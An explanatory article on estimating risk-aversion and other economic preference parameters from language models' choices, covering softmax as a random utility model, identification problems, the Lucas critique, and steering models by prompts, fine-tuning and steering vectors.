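# Using estimated preference parameters to predict and steer the choices of language models

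## What a preference parameter is and how language models make choices

A preference parameter is a number that describes how a chooser trades one thing off against another, such as how much extra return an investor wants before taking on more risk. Economists have long estimated these numbers from people's choices. They now do the same for large language models because people have started using them to negotiate, help decide on loans and advise households on saving. If the numbers hold steady, people could use them to predict what a model will choose or to make it choose differently.

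In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, for example, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask a model to choose between two options for an annual financial portfolio. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation, which measures how widely actual returns tend to scatter around the expected return, of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They ask the model to answer with only one letter, and the prompt doesn't indicate how large a loss would be acceptable or when anyone will need the money.

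B earns more on average than A, but its returns vary more, so a person could pick either without making an arithmetic mistake. The instruction doesn't specify how much extra return justifies the extra risk, so the model has to supply that tradeoff.

### Utility functions and three of their parameters

Economists write an exchange rate of this kind into a utility function, a formula that turns each option into a single score so that the preferred option gets the highest one. In Buchanan and Foster's version, a return of x percent scores x − βx². Averaging that over everything that might happen gives

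V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and R is the average squared return, which measures risk. The risk-aversion parameter β is how much the chooser penalizes that risk. A positive β means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return matters, and a negative β means risk seeking.

For option A, R is 10² + 5² = 125. For option B, it is 20² + 12² = 544. Moving from A to B adds 7 points of return but raises R by 419, so B scores higher as long as β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. With β at 0.01, the scores are 3.75 for A and 6.56 for B. With β at 0.02, they are 2.5 and 1.12, so the choice changes from B to A.

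Buchanan and Foster's estimates for twelve models run from about 0.003 to 0.011, so the formula predicts that all of them will pick B. If the alternative to A were instead a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, the threshold would drop to about 0.0057 and the models would split. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B), with an estimated β of 0.0031, should then take the riskier portfolio, while Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B), at 0.0114, should choose A. The formula is only an approximation, and it behaves slightly oddly at high returns. Because it penalises squared returns, the score for a single year's return starts to fall once the return passes a certain level, which is about 44% at Ministral's β.

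Inequality aversion needs two weights. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wanted to explain why people in laboratory games often share money and turn down lopsided offers. Their formula for two players, with a for the weight on being behind and g for the weight on being ahead, is

U = own payoff − a × (how far the other player is ahead) − g × (how far the chooser is ahead)

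where a shortfall counts as zero, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Suppose a player has $10 to divide and the other player must take what comes, a set-up known as the dictator game. Keeping $8 puts the divider $6 ahead. With g at 0.3 that split scores 8 − 1.8 = 6.2, which beats the 5 from an even split. With g at 0.6 it scores 4.4, and the even split wins. The switch comes at g = 0.5, where a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over.

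The weight a applies to the player who gets the smaller share. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. Accepting $2 out of $10 scores 2 − 6a, which is below zero when a exceeds one third, so a player with a weight that high will refuse the $2. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as g, since people seem to suffer more from being behind than from being ahead.

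Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford had language models play the divider in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). Most models offered close to half, which points to a g above 0.5, but Google's Gemma 3 offered little or nothing, which points to a g below 0.5.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a chooser gives to a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today. A payoff k periods away gets the weight δ^k, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ is the discount rate. For example, suppose a chooser is offered $100 now or $120 in two years, and utility equals the dollar amount. At a discount rate of 5% a year (δ of about 0.95), the later sum is worth about $109 today, so the chooser waits. At 10% (δ of about 0.91), it is worth about $99, so the chooser takes the $100.

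The formula comes from a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson, who thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the assumption anyway, and in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) review the results. Estimates of human discount rates vary enormously across studies and even within them. They attribute this partly to differences in how researchers asked the questions and partly to the formula, which combines many separate motives for caring less about the future into one number.

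A job-search task that Cook and colleagues gave to language models illustrates the difficulty. The model plays an unemployed worker who gets a wage offer every day and can accept it permanently or wait for a better one. Patient workers hold out longer. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying in each period, and a 5% chance of death multiplies the discount factor, δ, by 0.95. A perfectly patient worker facing that risk therefore makes the same decisions as an immortal one with a δ of 0.95. Cook and colleagues can correct for this because they set the risk, but an analyst looking at choices outside a designed task would usually have to guess it.

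### How a model arrives at a letter

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, a neural network processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The program then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

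Whoever runs the model can make the draw more or less random by first dividing every logit by a number τ, the temperature. With u for the logits, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example where the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words.

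| Next word | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The order of the words stays the same at every temperature. What changes is how often a lower-ranked word gets through.

Buchanan and Foster end their portfolio prompt with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice. The odds between A and B then depend only on the difference between their logits, divided by the temperature. If B's logit is 1 higher than A's, B gets 73% of the two letters' combined probability at a temperature of 1, and 88% at 0.5. Economists already had a formula of the same form for noisy human choices, called the random utility model. It includes a parameter, the choice scale κ, that sets how strongly a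 difference in utility affects the odds.

A model can also assign some probability to tokens that name neither option. Most of the models assigned very little to these tokens, but Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) assigned about a quarter.

Answering with a single letter, without reasoning first, is a narrow kind of choice. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Because every token a model produces becomes part of the text it processes next, that reasoning can shift the logits on A and B. Buchanan and Foster left such models out and describe their target as the default preference a model brings before it reasons. That target suits a model that answers directly, but it is less clear how it relates to the choices of an agent that deliberates for an hour over the same portfolio.

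### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering vectors

A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to continue. Rewording it, for example by adding a line about the largest bearable loss to the portfolio question, changes the model's activations but not its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to the logits, and weights are the numbers set by training.

A persona prompt describes a character and asks the model to answer as that character would. Cook and colleagues, for instance, had models divide a pot of money while thinking like Kayla, a 54-year-old married secretary with a competitive streak. The description doesn't give a value of g, so the model has to infer Kayla's attitude to sharing from the other details.

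Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights. An instruction works only while it remains in the context, as Buchanan and Foster point out, whereas the effect of fine-tuning persists without an instruction.

A steering vector changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. To build one, Cook and colleagues run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and take the difference between the resulting activations. They then multiply that difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activations while the model works on a new question. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can do it only with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

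### Stated and revealed preferences

In this kind of work, "preference" means a pattern in choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another. They use this definition to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. A model can have a β of 0.005 in this sense whatever the answer is.

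Asking the model how much risk it likes would be easier than using the menus, but the reply would be a stated preference. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) takes this distinction from economics. It treats the principles a model gives in answer to a general question as stated preferences, and the model's decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed preferences.

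Changing how a language model describes itself does not always change its choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added steering vectors to four small open-weight models and compared how the models answered personality and risk questionnaires with how they played two games of chance. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person usually changed how the models described themselves, but had no more effect on their play than random vectors did.

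The measured size of the gap depends partly on which answers a researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models, once from abstract questions and once from dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 (405B) had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also accepted "equal" or "depends" and the researchers dropped those neutral replies from the ranking. When the dilemmas accepted neutral replies too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they chose the neutral option so often that few decisive choices remained. The portfolio question also accepts only A or B, so a model will pick a letter whether or not it leans consistently either way.

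Researchers also disagree about what counts as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues require the model to carry out its choice, so a model that picks the longer of two sorting tasks must then do the sorting. They criticize Gu, Wang and Han because a model that diverts an imaginary trolley has faced only a hypothetical choice. The portfolio question fails the same test, since no money moves after the model answers B, but Buchanan and Foster call that single token a revealed preference. The disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about the empirical question of whether a model that answers B would also buy B if it controlled a brokerage account.

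## The argument from measured preferences to predictable control

Buchanan and Foster measure a model's risk aversion, check whether its choices are consistent, and then shift the measured value by fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to control a model's choices this way needs five things to be true:

1. A few parameters, such as β and κ, summarize the model's choices.
2. The data identify those parameters, meaning that only one set of values fits.
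3. The parameters stay fixed when the wording, the menu or the setting changes.
4. An intervention can move a parameter to a target value.
5. The moved parameter governs choices outside the setting where someone moved it.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for forecasting. Steering needs premises 4 and 5 as well.

### What fails without each premise

A regression will return a value of β whether or not the chooser trades return against risk. Suppose a model rejects any portfolio with a standard deviation above 20% and takes the highest return among the rest. Its choices look risk-averse, so the regression might estimate β at 0.005. If the model must then choose between a 30% return with a standard deviation of 21% and a 3% return with a standard deviation of 19%, it takes the second, even though the utility formula scores the first at about 28 and the second at about 1. Premise 1 is false for this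 model, but the estimate of β alone doesn't show this.

Premise 2 can fail even when premise 1 holds. In a 1949 article, the economist Tjalling Koopmans divided inference about economic behavior into two steps. The first is to infer the probability distribution behind the observations, and the second is to infer the parameters of behavior from that distribution. He called the second step the identification problem, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

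For example, suppose that in every menu the riskier portfolio offers 5 more points of return and adds 500 to R. One model has a κ of 0.2 and a β of 0.004, so its log odds of taking the riskier portfolio are 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6. Another has a κ of 0.6 and a β of 0.008, which gives 0.6 × (5 − 4) = 0.6. Both take the riskier portfolio about 65% of the time, so no one could distinguish them by their choices, even over a million such menus. If the riskier portfolio added 700 to R instead, the first model would take it 61% of the time and the second 41%.

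If premise 3 is false, the estimate describes how a model responds to a particular prompt wording. Suppose β is 0.004 when a question mentions an annual portfolio and 0.008 when it presents the same numbers as a pension. A forecaster would then need a separate estimate for each wording. That might be manageable for a bank that sends every customer the same form, but an agent that reads emails and web pages will encounter wordings that nobody has tested.

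Premise 4 matters only for steering. Without it, a company could still measure several models and pick the one whose β suits its clients, but it couldn't set a model's β.

Without premise 5, a bank could train β up to 0.008 on portfolio questions and find that the model buys no more insurance than before. Premise 3 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the model's preference before training. A model could start with the same β for portfolios and insurance and have different values for the two after training.

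### Structural parameters and the Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem when they tried to predict the effects of government policy. In his 1953 essay "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction", Jacob Marschak asked when a decision-maker needs to know the parameters behind an observed pattern. One of his examples was a monopolist that pays a tax on its product. While the tax stays the same, the firm can find its most profitable output from past records of output and profit. If the tax changes to a level the firm has never faced, those records no longer show what each output would earn. The firm then has to work out its best output from its costs and its customers' demand, which the tax does not change. Parameters that stay the same when a policy changes are called structural.

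In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas used this point to criticize the large statistical models that economists were using to advise governments, and he credited Marschak with anticipating it. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high.

In Lucas's version, sellers produce more when they think that the price of their own product has risen relative to other prices. They can't observe the general price level directly, so they mistake part of any unexpected inflation for a rise in their own relative price. This gives

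output gap = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, and s is how strongly sellers respond to a surprise.

Suppose s is 0.5, and inflation has varied around 2% for so long that sellers expect 2%. A statistician who fits a line to those years will find that the output gap equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The line forecasts well. In a year with 4% inflation, for example, it correctly predicts that output will be 1% above trend.

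Now a government decides to hold inflation at 6% permanently, because the fitted line predicts output 2% above trend. Once sellers expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them and the output gap is zero. The −1 in the fitted line was −0.5 times the inflation that sellers expected, and the new policy changes this term to −3.

Even s is only partly structural. It depends on how willing sellers are to shift production between periods, which Lucas expected to be fairly stable, but also on how erratic general inflation is. If a policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers will attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

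The resulting errors can be large. Lucas also looked at a tax credit for business investment. Other economists had estimated its effects by assuming that firms would regard it as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to disappear soon have a reason to invest immediately. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts a year on average and then disappears for five would have about 4.5 times the effect of the standard estimate, and that one that comes often but never lasts would have about 7 times the effect.

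Lucas did not dispute that the statistical models forecast well. He thought this was partly because forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting the constants after a run of errors. An analyst who re-estimated a language model's β every week could build a good forecasting record in the same way, but that record would provide little evidence of how β changes when someone rewrites the prompt.

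According to Sims's *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), academic macroeconomists had largely come to see the older approach as discredited by the early 1980s. Many turned to parameters of technology and taste, including risk aversion, assuming that policy doesn't change them. Rust's *The Limits of Inference with Theory* casts doubt on that assumption too, warning that truly structural parameters may not exist. In practice, then, the useful question is which changes don't affect β.

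Lucas's mechanism doesn't carry over directly to language models. Sellers revise their expectations as they experience a new policy, whereas a model with fixed weights that sees each menu in a fresh session learns nothing from one menu to the next. But a fitted relationship can still depend on something that stayed constant during data collection. If every menu listed the safer portfolio first, and the model tended to choose whichever option came first, a simple estimate of β would be too high. The estimate would predict choices well with that order but poorly if the order were reversed.

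Fine-tuning adds a complication because it changes the weights that produced the relationship. The developer wants to change β, but also needs everything else in the formula to stay the same or change in a known way.

### Prediction, training and obedience

Predicting a model's choices and steering them are separate abilities. A customer who has measured a closed model's β may know which portfolio it will pick but have no way to change the model's weights. Conversely, adding "be careful with this money" to a prompt may push a model towards safer portfolios every time, even though nobody can predict how far.

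Training can also teach a model to give the wanted answers without changing its preference. Suppose a developer wants a cautious model and fine-tunes it on 500 menus in which the safer portfolio is always option A. The model may learn only to answer A, in which case it will choose the safer portfolio on all 500 menus but the riskier one when someone swaps the labels. A preference can also change without any training on the choices it affects. If training on insurance questions made the model more averse to risk in general, its portfolio choices would change too, even though the training data contained no portfolios.

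Mazeika, Yin and colleagues suggest in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that intervening on a model's values could be more direct than shaping its outputs. But a developer may use much the same examples for both, so only the model's choices on new cases can show whether it acquired a preference or a habit of answering "A".

Obedience to an instruction can also look like a preference. A stockbroker who gambles at weekends may still buy government bonds for a retired client who asked for safety. An economist who estimated the broker's risk aversion from those purchases would be measuring the client's. Similarly, a model told to minimize risk will appear to have a very high β until someone deletes the instruction. By contrast, a model that keeps turning down the riskier portfolio after being told to consider only expected return is making risk-averse choices against its instructions.

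For some purposes, the user only needs the model to obey. Relying on obedience becomes a problem when the instruction is missing, is ambiguous, or conflicts with another one.

### Is a utility function a cause or a summary?

Talk of changing a preference suggests that a preference is something inside the chooser. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a utility function describes any such thing.

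Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, treat preference as a summary of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break their position into three claims: that only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, that two theories are equivalent if they imply the same choices, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some objective. Gul and Pesendorfer don't object to economists taking inspiration from psychology, but in a passage quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they object to using neuroscience evidence to reject standard economic models.

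Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real mental states. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, and the best theories of choice likewise require preferences and beliefs. Dietrich and List also think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and tools as evidence for theories about how people lived.

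They illustrate why this matters with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is not offered, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples can produce both choices, because medium beats small in the first and loses to it in the second. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about taking apples in company. All of these explanations fit both choices, but they can lead to different choices elsewhere. For instance, a guest who only wants approval might take the large apple when alone.

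If β only summarizes a model's choices, then steering the model means changing those choices, and the new β summarizes the changed choices. The new β gives no independent reason to expect choices in other tasks to change as well, so a researcher would have to test those tasks. A change in the model's activations would not count as steering until it changed a choice.

If β describes a cause, changing that cause should affect every choice it helps produce, including choices not covered in training. But the developer has to find the right cause. One model might avoid risky portfolios because it penalizes risk, and another because it has learned that financial advice should sound cautious. Both could have the same measured β. Training the second model to give bolder advice would lower its β on portfolio questions, but might not change how it trades when it isn't advising anyone.

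Dietrich and List's argument is weaker for language models than for people, because it supports belief in preferences where a theory of preferences is already well established, and for language models premises 1 to 3 are still in question. They also reject the view that explanations in terms of brain processes should replace explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, so their position doesn't imply that a preference has a simple physical location. A model could likewise have a real preference that doesn't correspond to any single direction in its activations, so the failure of one steering vector wouldn't prove that the preference was absent.

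Both sides accept choices as evidence, so a developer can test whether steering works without settling the dispute first.

### What "predictably" requires

Steering a preference predictably requires a target stated beforehand, a graded response, a held-out test and known side effects, not just an intervention that changes some answers.

The developer should write down a numerical target and a margin of error before intervening. Otherwise, a developer could try twenty prompts, find one that produces a β of 0.008, and claim that 0.008 was the target. The right margin depends on which choices matter. For example, moving β from 0.005 to 0.006 doesn't affect the earlier choice between the 5% and 12% portfolios, but it reverses the choice between the 5% and 10% portfolios.

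A graded response means that a small increase in the intervention's strength moves β a little in the intended direction, and that settings between two tested ones give values in between. An intervention that hits one low target and one high target might only be switching the model between a bold manner and a cautious one. If the response is graded, a developer can estimate how β varies with the setting and use that to choose a setting for a target nobody has tried. Lucas proposed a similar approach for economic policy, estimating how the parameters of people's behavior vary with the parameters of the policy.

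A held-out test uses cases excluded from estimation and training. It proves more when those cases differ more from the ones already used. Portfolio menus with new numbers can show that a model has learned more than a list of answers. Premise 5 needs a harder test, such as a differently worded question, an insurance decision or a sequence of actual trades.

Even when training moves β to its target, developers need to measure the side effects. Training might change κ, for example. At a temperature of 1, a model with a κ of 1 picks an option that scores one point higher 73% of the time, while a model with a κ of 0.1 picks it only 52% of the time. Both could have the intended β, but the second would choose almost at random. Training could also make the model more sensitive to the order of the options, change how it divides money with other people, or make it worse at arithmetic. Some of these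 changes may be acceptable, but a developer who hasn't checked for them can't predict how the steered model will behave.

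## How preference parameters are estimated from a model's choices

Buchanan and Foster's method relies on a link between softmax and the random utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden made a standard statistical tool in the early 1970s. In that model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock that varies from choice to choice, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total.

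### From softmax to random utility

For a language model, the logit u_i plays the part of the fixed utility, and the temperature τ sets the size of the shock:

U_i = u_i + τε_i

Each ε_i is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)).

To work out how often token i wins, hold its own shock fixed. Another token j loses to it whenever ε_j is below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. Because the shocks are independent, the chance that all the other tokens lose is the product of their separate chances. Averaging that product over every possible value of ε_i, with t = exp(−ε_i), leaves

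P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)

and 1/K is the softmax formula. A program that added Gumbel noise to the logits and took the largest total would pick each token exactly as often as one that samples from softmax.

In slides for a conference talk, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, call this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor". They are right, but the equivalence holds for any logits at all, including the ones that complete "So long and thanks for". It doesn't show that a model weighs return against risk. That claim comes in with a further assumption:

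u_i = κV_i + ζ

Here V is the portfolio score μ − βR, and ζ is a constant that all the options in a prompt share. This assumption could be false, so it needs testing against data.

Open-weight language models have an advantage over human subjects because a researcher can read their logits directly and knows the distribution of the noise, which the sampling program creates. An economist who studies people never observes their utilities and has to assume a distribution for the random shocks to them.

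### Two slopes and a ratio

Subtracting one option's logit from the other's removes ζ and leaves

u_A − u_B = κ(Δμ − βΔR) = κΔμ − κβΔR

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences in expected return and in R. A regression of the logit gap on these two differences gives a slope for return, which is κ, and a slope for risk, which is −κβ. Dividing the risk slope by the return slope and reversing the sign gives β.

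In principle, two menus are enough to estimate κ and β. The two models discussed earlier both had log odds of 0.6 when the riskier portfolio offered 5 more points of return and added 500 to R. If it adds 700 instead, the log odds of the model with the lower κ drop to 0.44. The extra 200 of R therefore lowers the log odds by 0.16, or 0.0008 per unit. At that rate, the original 500 lowered them by 0.4, so the 5 points of return must have raised them by 1.0, or 0.2 per point. That makes κ 0.2 and β 0.0008/0.2 = 0.004. The other model's log odds drop to −0.36, and the same arithmetic gives a κ of 0.6 and a β of 0.008.

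Buchanan and Foster built their menus from 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, because every positive β predicts the same choice for those pairs. From the remaining pairs, they used an algorithm to pick menus in which Δμ and ΔR varied widely and as independently of each other as possible. They gave the open-weight models 680 of these menus and the closed models 400.

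### Removing the advantage of coming first

Many language models favor whichever option comes first. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster present every menu twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. Suppose the model's preference contributes s to the gap between A and B, and coming first contributes b. The gap is s + b in the original order and −s + b after the swap. Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels b, and half the result is s.

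Suppose a menu offers a safer portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 35%. R is 15² + 8² = 289 for the safer portfolio and 35² + 10² = 1,325 for the riskier one. The riskier portfolio returns 2 points more, but its R is 1,036 higher, so a chooser with a β of 2/1,036, or about 0.0019, is indifferent between the two.

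Alibaba's Qwen 3 (14B), with a κ of 0.632 and a β of 0.0033, should favor the safer portfolio by about 0.9 logits. Listing a portfolio first adds about 1.4 logits in its favor on average. The safer portfolio's advantage is therefore 2.3 logits when it is listed first and −0.5 when it is listed second, and the model picks it 91% and 38% of the time, respectively. Averaging 2.3 and −0.5 removes the effect of order and gives 0.9 again.

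Swapping the order of the options gives a cleaner β, but it also removes the position effect, which a forecaster has to add back in to predict an actual answer. Without it, a gap of 0.9 implies that the model picks the safer portfolio 71% of the time, which is wrong for either order.

### Reading logits and counting answers

For the open-weight models, one pass through the network gives the exact logit gap for a menu, so the researchers don't need to repeat the question. Temperature doesn't affect the gap because it only applies later, when the program draws a token.

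Companies generally don't release raw logits for their closed models, so Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1, asked each estimation question 20 times in separate sessions, and counted the answers. They then used maximum likelihood to find the slopes that make the observed counts most probable. A constant in the formula corrects for the average advantage of option A. This correction is coarser than subtracting the two orders menu by menu, which also works when the advantage differs between menus.

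Counting choices loses information on easy menus, where a model nearly always picks the same option. If the model picks A 14 times out of 20, the estimated log odds are about 0.85. If it picks A all 20 times, the count is consistent with log odds of 4 or 10. In the likelihood calculation, a menu's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. This is 0.25 for an even split but about 0.01 when the model picks A 99% of the time.

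A researcher can also estimate only κ/τ from the counts, so finding κ requires knowing the temperature, τ. The researcher can still recover β if a company keeps the temperature secret, because τ divides both slopes and cancels in their ratio.

A model's stated choice probabilities are unreliable, although prompting for them would take less compute. In a study of demand curves, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the probabilities a model stated differed from those its choices implied. Even token probabilities from OpenAI's interface varied between runs of the same prompt at a temperature of 0.

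### Estimates for twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested models available in June 2026 that could answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Some were already old, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table lists the models from most to least risk averse. The last column shows the formula's result for the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, without any position effect.

| Model | β | κ | Picks the safer portfolio |
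| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 88% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 74% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 70% |
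| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 71% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 59% |

The percentages for the closed models could be off by about five points, because Buchanan and Foster round those models' β to three decimals.

Every β is positive and statistically distinguishable from zero. The highest β is nearly four times the lowest, while the highest κ is 38 times the lowest. All twelve models have a β above 0.0019, so the formula predicts that each will pick the safer portfolio more than half the time. The predicted share depends heavily on κ.

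For GPT-4o, the safer portfolio scores 0.007 × 1036 − 2 = 5.3 points higher. Multiplying this difference by a κ of 0.381 gives log odds of 2.0, or an 88% probability of choosing the safer portfolio. Llama 3.1 (8B) is more risk averse, so the difference is larger, about 7.4 points. But with a κ of 0.039, the log odds are 0.29, and the model picks the safer portfolio only 57% of the time.

So β alone doesn't predict choices. A buyer who sorted the table by β to find a cautious model would choose Ministral, but Gemma 4, with less than half of Ministral's β, almost never picks the riskier portfolio on this menu. Setting the temperature near zero would remove most of the difference between the models' choices, because every model would then nearly always pick its higher-scoring option.

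### Noise mistaken for preference

Counting how often a chooser picks the safer option is a simpler way to measure caution, but it can mislead. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, show how with an example of two people, Ann and Beth. They have the same attitude to risk, but Beth sometimes makes mistakes. Both go down a list of choices in which the risky option gets steadily better.

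Suppose the list has ten choices and Ann picks the safe option in only the first three. Beth has the same preferences but picks the option she likes less 10% of the time. On average she makes 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4 safe choices, so she looks more cautious than Ann. On a list where Ann makes seven safe choices, Beth averages 6.6 and looks less cautious.

Andersson and colleagues gave two such lists to a large sample of Danes. People with lower cognitive ability appeared more risk averse on one list and less risk averse on the other. The link between ability and risk aversion disappeared once the statistical model let the amount of noise vary with ability. A meta-analysis of 30 studies, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, also found no credible link.

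Raising a language model's temperature has the same effect as switching from Ann to Beth. Going from a temperature of 1 to 2 would cut GPT-4o's rate of safe choices from 88% to 73% on the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, but raise it from 18% to 32% on the earlier menu, with returns of 5% and 12%. An analyst who only counted safe choices would conclude from one menu that the model had become bolder and from the other that it had become more cautious. The model's β would not have changed, and a forecast based on either count would fail on the other menu.

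Andersson and colleagues recommend using lists that balance the two biases and estimating the noise along with the preference. Buchanan and Foster do the latter by estimating κ. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further with a Bayesian method that carries uncertainty about the noise and other behavioral parameters into the preference estimates. These methods still require assumptions about the noise. For example, Buchanan and Foster assume that κ is the same for every prompt, which would be false for a model that chose more randomly in long prompts than in short ones.

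### Beliefs mistaken for preference

The formula assumes that the model treats the numbers on the menu as accurate. It might not, because it has learned from a lot of text in which investments turned out to be riskier than advertised. Suppose a model has a β of 0.005 but treats every standard deviation as 1.2 times the stated one. It then responds to 1.44 times the stated variance, so the regression will give a β of about 0.007.

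The inflated estimate does little harm to forecasts on menus with the same wording, because it reflects both the model's belief and its preference. The forecast fails when the belief changes. For example, a model choosing between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% will favor the safer portfolio if its β is above 0.0057. An estimate of 0.007 correctly predicts that choice on an ordinary menu. But if the model works out the risk for itself from a reliable price history, it has no reason to inflate the figures, and with an actual β of 0.005 it will favor the riskier portfolio.

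Portfolio menus keep this problem fairly small by stating the return and the risk. The problem is worse when a model has to estimate the odds itself, as when it decides whether to approve a loan. A refusal could reflect either caution or a low estimate of the borrower's chance of repaying.

The usual remedy is to measure beliefs separately. Yamin and colleagues, cited in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), test whether a model's reported beliefs agree with its later behavior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reads an agent's preference among four actions from its logits and separately estimates its beliefs about locations. In one example, reasoning made the estimated beliefs much less certain but led to a better action. A researcher who inferred the beliefs from the action would probably have concluded that they had become more certain.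 Separate measurement can also mislead, because the belief a model reports may not be the one that drives its choice.

### The wrong formula

Different formulas can fit the same menus but make different predictions about others. Suppose a model really scores portfolios as μ − 0.2σ, so each point of standard deviation lowers the score by 0.2 points. On the menu with the 8% and 10% portfolios, the safer one scores 2.0 points higher. Buchanan and Foster's formula with a β of 0.004 gives almost the same difference, 2.1.

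Consider a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 60%, and another with a 16% return and a standard deviation of 80%. The model's own scoring puts the riskier portfolio 2 points ahead, but the fitted formula puts the safer one 5.8 points ahead because it squares the standard deviation. Both portfolios are riskier than any on Buchanan and Foster's menus, which stop at a standard deviation of 55%.

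Within that range, their formula fits the data well but not exactly. For the open-weight models, it explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps. Buchanan and Foster also re-estimated κ and β for those models on randomly drawn menus. If the formula were exactly right, neither should have changed much. β moved by 12% at most, but κ rose for all seven models, by between 7% and 47%.

A likely reason is that randomly drawn menus contain smaller differences between portfolios, and that the logit gap stops growing in proportion to the difference when one portfolio is much better than the other. If so, κ depends on which menus the researcher chooses. For Gemma 2, the new estimates raise the predicted rate of safe choices on the 8% and 10% menu from 82% to 89%. The share of variation explained also fell, to between 48% and 71%, although it should fall somewhat when the menus vary less.

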